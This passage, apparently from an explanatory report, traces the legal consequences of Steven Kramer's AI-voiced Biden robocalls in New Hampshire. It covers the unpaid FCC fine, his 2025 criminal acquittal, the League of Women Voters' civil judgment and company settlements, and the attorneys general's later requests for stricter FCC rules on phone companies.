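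Roberts explained that when an order goes unpaid, the FCC cannot seize property, charge interest or hold the order against the recipient in other proceedings. The order's only legal effect is to let the Justice Department sue. In that lawsuit, the court must consider the facts and the law afresh, and the government must prove its case to a jury if the defendant wants one.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with that account of the law but dissented because AT&T and Verizon had paid believing they had to. The FCC had told them that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, the same words it used in Kramer's order.

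Kramer was therefore entitled to ignore the fine, and his silence before the FCC would not count against him in court. The Justice Department has until the end of September 2029, five years after the order, to sue, but it does not have to. A jury could reject the FCC's findings or reduce the $6 million. The government would still have Kramer's emails and recorded interview, and his acquittal would not prevent a civil suit, which has a lower standard of proof.

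The suit against Scott Rhodes shows that such a suit can succeed. In 2018 Rhodes sent thousands of robocalls with inflammatory messages and false local caller ID numbers. He targeted the area around Brooklyn, Iowa, after a local woman was murdered, and sent more than 2,000 calls to Charlottesville, Virginia, during the prosecution of a man who had killed a woman at a far-right rally there. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*, the FCC fined him $9,918,000 in January 2021, and the department sued in Montana that September. The court eventually imposed the full amount and ordered him not to break the robocall laws again.

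Rhodes lost without a jury trial because the judge granted summary judgment, which a court can do when the important facts are not genuinely in dispute. Kramer's right to ask for a jury therefore does not guarantee that one would hear his case. The Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment against Rhodes in *United States of America v. Scott Rhodes* (2026) on 9 June 2026, five days after the AT&T decision. According to TCPAWorld's *THE CONSEQUENCES OF SPOOFING* (2026), it rejected his argument that he had not personally placed the calls. That would help the government against Kramer, who also used a calling company, although the court did not publish its decision as a precedent.

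Even if the government wins a suit, it gets only a court order to pay and must then collect the money. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more people may now refuse to pay FCC fines and wait to see whether the government sues. The Justice Department might decline some cases after weighing the evidence, its resources and its other priorities. The Rhodes suit took four years and nine months from filing to the appeal ruling. If the department sued Kramer on the last possible day and the case moved at the same pace, it would end in mid-2034.

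## The acquittal, the civil judgment and the attorneys general's later demands, 2025 to 2026

Kramer could ignore the FCC, but he had to answer New Hampshire's criminal charges in person. The state announced his indictment on 23 May 2024, the day the FCC proposed its fines. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors picked 13 people in four counties who had received the call and charged Kramer with both offences for each.

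By the time of the trial, 22 charges remained. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that the county cases became a single trial with 11 counts of each offence, but does not explain the lower number. Since the charges came in pairs, the state had probably dropped those involving two of the 13 recipients.

The indictment's voter suppression charges alleged three kinds of deception: the disguised source of the call, the artificial voice and the misleading information in the message.

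The impersonation law was a poorer fit because it applies to a person who places a call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate". Kramer had neither spoken on the call nor dialled it, so the state also alleged that he was legally accountable for what others had done.

### A trial about whether the primary counted

Prosecutors wanted to exclude the national party's dispute with New Hampshire from the trial, arguing that it was irrelevant and might confuse the jury. Judge Elizabeth Leonard refused in March 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). She considered the party's actions, and Kramer's understanding of them, relevant to his motive and intent. However, she accepted as fact that the state had held its presidential primary, as the law defines it, on 23 January 2024. Jurors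 would be told this but did not have to accept it.

The trial opened in Belknap County Superior Court on 5 June 2025. Ramer reported in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that prosecutor Brendan O'Donnell focused on signs that Kramer knew he was doing wrong. Kramer had paid Carpenter through his father's account and had invented a client's name when he emailed one of the calling companies. He had not contacted the authorities until Carpenter identified him publicly.

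Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, called the message "opinion and commentary" on the Democratic National Committee's decision to block the state's delegates. Reid told the jury that Kramer "didn't see it as a real election, because it wasn't," and argued that the message never told anyone not to vote. The first half-dozen prosecution witnesses disagreed. One of them, Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call, asked, "How else would one take it?"

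The defence argued against the impersonation charges on the grounds that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. The first argument is weak, because the message could impersonate Biden without naming him if listeners recognised the voice. The second is stronger, because the law protects candidates and Biden had kept his name off the ballot, although he was running for president and won the primary on write-in votes.

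The defence called New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, to testify about the primary's status. He said its purpose was to elect delegates to the national convention, and that whether the party accepted those delegates "is on them", as Litterst reported in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused*. His answer separated the state's election from the party's use of the result, which was close to the prosecution's view. By the time of the trial, the party had dropped its threat not to seat the delegates.

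Kramer testified that he was "positive" he had done nothing illegal and had no regrets, according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*. Sullivan told the jury that he had called her months after the robocalls to say he wanted to expose the dangers of AI, but she had not believed him.

On 13 June the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. The verdict came without reasons, though Ramer wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence. They may have doubted that the primary was an election, that Kramer meant to keep anyone from voting, or that the message was clear enough to be deceptive. His low opinion of the primary was a logically weak defence, since a person can think an election is meaningless and still try to stop people voting in it. But the charge depended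 on what Kramer knew and intended, and Biden's own party had described the primary as "meaningless" two weeks before the calls.

### The League's lawsuit

The League's federal lawsuit against Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting rested on four laws, none of them at issue in the criminal trial:

- Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" people for voting, or to attempt it.
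- The TCPA restricts recorded calls to home lines.
- A New Hampshire law on recorded political messages requires them to state, within the first 30 seconds, on whose behalf the call is made and who is paying.
- A second New Hampshire law forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call, for instance with a false caller ID.

The plaintiffs first asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain the defendants while the case continued. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended against it in September 2024. Judge Steven McAuliffe did not rule until 27 March 2025, nearly five months after the presidential election. In the District Court's *Order*, he refused the injunction, agreeing with her that the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without it and that their request was too vague. The proposed injunction would have banned, among other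 things, any mass communication that broke any applicable law.

Life and Voice Broadcasting had meanwhile tried to end the case by arguing that the three voters had suffered no injury, since they had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. McAuliffe rejected this argument on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). He reasoned that the Voting Rights Act makes even a "clumsy and unsuccessful" attempt unlawful.

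McAuliffe found it harder to decide whether the League itself could sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court had held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing", meaning it cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose something. He let the League continue because the calls had interfered with its existing work of advising voters. In his order the next day, he wrote that its complaint met the requirement "if barely".

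The companies had a better argument, that the TCPA exempts political calls to home lines. McAuliffe did not decide whether the exemption applied, because even exempt calls must offer a working way to opt out. The rules require an automated system that adds the person to the caller's do-not-call list. Messages left on an answering machine must also give a toll-free number that connects to that system. Kramer's message gave Sullivan's cellphone number. It also invited people to press two, which McAuliffe did not discuss.

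The companies also denied having "initiated" the calls, a requirement for liability under the TCPA. McAuliffe assumed for the moment that they had not, but FCC rulings also extend liability to a company that is deeply involved in placing a call or knowingly lets clients use its platform illegally. Voice Broadcasting had suggested the opt-out sentence, which implied that it knew what the message said. That was enough for the claim to proceed, though the plaintiffs would still have had to prove it.

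### Whether a false message can be a threat

The Voting Rights Act claim was the most ambitious, because the statute prohibits intimidation and does not mention deception. McAuliffe found two threats in the message: that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November or have it count for less, and that they would undermine Biden's re-election. He relied largely on *Wohl*, a New York case against the men behind the 2020 robocalls for which the FCC had also imposed a fine. The court in that case held that intimidation includes messages that a reasonable recipient would take as a threat of injury, even non-violent injury.

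The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), a free-speech nonprofit, had urged the court to dismiss this claim. It argued that the message was "potentially deceptive speech, rather than a threat". Other parts of the same section prohibit specific kinds of false statement, which suggests that Congress did not regard lying to voters as a form of intimidation. The foundation cited a case from Albany, New York, in which a court found evidence that campaign workers had tricked absentee voters but not that they had intimidated them. It also argued that Kramer's script could be read innocently, as saying that the primary was not worth the trouble because a Democrat's vote would make more practical difference in November.

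The foundation draws a serious distinction between lies and threats. The callers in *Wohl* warned that voting by mail could lead to legal, economic and even physical harm. Kramer's message threatened nobody with punishment, and a listener had to misunderstand the electoral system to be frightened by it. McAuliffe answered that losing one's vote is itself a legal consequence, and that the message was designed to make people fear it. That is a reasonable reading of "save your vote". The second threat he identified is much harder to defend as a threat, since politicians of both parties routinely warn that voting the wrong way will help their opponents.

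The foundation also argued that the primary was not an election under the Voting Rights Act, which defines voting as whatever is necessary to make a vote "effective" in a primary or other election. No delegates depended on the result, and New Hampshire Democrats planned to choose their statewide delegates at a meeting in April. McAuliffe's order does not address this argument, which closely resembles the one Kramer's lawyer put to the jury three months later.

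The court also did not settle the foundation's main objection, that only the US attorney general can enforce section 11(b). Courts disagree on this point, although the Justice Department had supported the private plaintiffs in July 2024, according to the League of Women Voters. Lingo had raised the same objection, and the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement on the day of McAuliffe's ruling. Free Speech For People (2025), the advocacy group that represented the League, said the settlement terms were confidential.

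### What Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to

The two remaining companies settled in May 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that Kramer's robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of the Voting Rights Act. The judgment does not require them to pay damages, and each side covered its own legal costs. It does require changes to how they handle calls:

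1. A client must sign a statement for each number it wants to display. An automated system then checks that every scheduled campaign has one and that the client who signed it is the client using the number.
2. An employee must review the campaign and listen to the recording before approving it.
3. If the review finds a spoofed number or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse to work with that client again and alert the authorities.

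A compliance team trained to recognise deceptive messages must be on duty whenever calls may legally go out. If the companies break these terms, the court can hold them in contempt.

A dishonest client can sign one of these statements, just as it could sign the form Lingo had relied on. The statements are still an improvement because each covers a particular number, while Life's old form covered none. Having an employee listen to the recording is a better safeguard. Anyone who had played Kramer's file would have heard what sounded like the president advising people not to vote in a primary two days away. Lingo's settlement with the FCC contains no such check, and Lingo would have had less opportunity to do one because it received calls in bulk rather than an audio file from a client.

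### How three voters won $7,500 each

Kramer never responded to the lawsuit. The court entered a default against him in August 2024, which meant he had conceded the facts in the complaint, but it delayed judgment until the claims against the companies were resolved. He missed a hearing in September 2025. The following month, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Saint-Marc found him liable on all four claims. Although he had not dialled the calls, he was responsible for the companies that acted for him.

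The damages came from fixed amounts in three of the four laws. Each law allows a court to triple the amount for a knowing or wilful violation.

| Violation | Basic amount | Tripled |
|---|---|---|
| TCPA: recorded call without consent | $500 | $1,500 |
| State law: no statement of who was calling and paying | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| State law: false origin of the call | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total for each voter | $2,500 | $7,500 |

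The three voters were due a total of $22,500, plus interest. The disputed Voting Rights Act claim did not increase that amount. Saint-Marc cited the FCC's findings to show that Kramer had acted knowingly, so the FCC's order helped the voters even though Kramer had not paid the fine.

She also recommended a permanent injunction covering the whole country, but not the one the plaintiffs had proposed, which began by ordering Kramer to obey the relevant laws. Courts dislike such orders because they do not tell a person exactly what to avoid. Her version forbids him to:

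- organise deceptive robocalls that intimidate or coerce voters, or attempt to
- use automatic dialling for election calls with a convincingly manipulated recording of someone who has not consented
- display false caller ID information on election calls
- send recorded political messages that fail to identify the sponsor and who is paying
- knowingly misrepresent the origin of a campaign call.

A year earlier, the judge had found no irreparable harm to justify an injunction. She now thought Kramer was likely to repeat his conduct "given his attitude", and he had not appeared in the case to argue otherwise.

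McAuliffe approved Saint-Marc's report on 20 November 2025. The result is a weak precedent because nobody contested the facts or argued the other side of the law. McAuliffe (2025) wrote in *Order* that he approved the report because nobody had objected to it. Saint-Marc had also assumed "without deciding" that private plaintiffs may sue under section 11(b). Caren Short, the League's director of legal and research, nonetheless called the result a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections, according to Insurance Journal. Neither this ruling nor the one of March 2025 binds another court. The March ruling is more useful to future plaintiffs because lawyers argued both sides, but it decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue.

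Kramer refused to pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he said in an email to the Associated Press. But the court had entered the default more than nine months before the acquittal, so the acquittal cannot explain his silence. It also did not protect him from the civil claims, because they arose under different laws and had a lower standard of proof. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People said the plaintiffs would explore further action if he did not pay. They are in a stronger position than the FCC because they already have a court judgment.

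### From warning letters to requests for new rules

The attorneys general took no part in the League's lawsuit, but they could build on one of the cases McAuliffe cited. In 2023 a federal court in Florida allowed that state's attorney general to pursue a phone company, Smartbiz Telecom, under the TCPA. Smartbiz had received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls on its network and had continued to carry such calls. The Task Force had counted more than twice as many traceback notices to Lingo, but had sent it only warnings.

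New Hampshire had also passed two laws on deepfakes in 2024, too late to apply to Kramer. House Bill 1596 requires political advertising to disclose deceptive uses of AI, and House Bill 1432 prohibits certain harmful uses of deepfakes and allows victims to sue. By June 2025, half the states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, according to figures from the watchdog group Public Citizen reported by the Associated Press. That month, Republicans in the U.S. House were trying to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Later in 2025, as President Trump considered other ways to press states to stop regulating AI, 36 attorneys general, including New Hampshire's, wrote to Congress to oppose overriding state laws on the technology's risks.

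In 2026 about 49 attorneys general asked the FCC three times for stricter rules on phone companies. In July they asked for tougher checks on customers, in September for providers to vet the upstream companies they accept calls from, and in November for better policing of the Robocall Mitigation Database. Lingo had already agreed to customer checks and upstream vetting in its settlement with the FCC, but those duties bind only Lingo and last three years, while an FCC rule could cover the whole industry and need not expire.

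The November request bears on the other two. Under Lingo's settlement, an active entry in the database counts as a sign that a company is fit to do business with, but the entry means little if nobody checks what companies file. All three requests concern who sends calls and which companies carry them, and they would make it harder for an unknown or disreputable company to reach the network. However, Lingo already knew Life and had it in its records.
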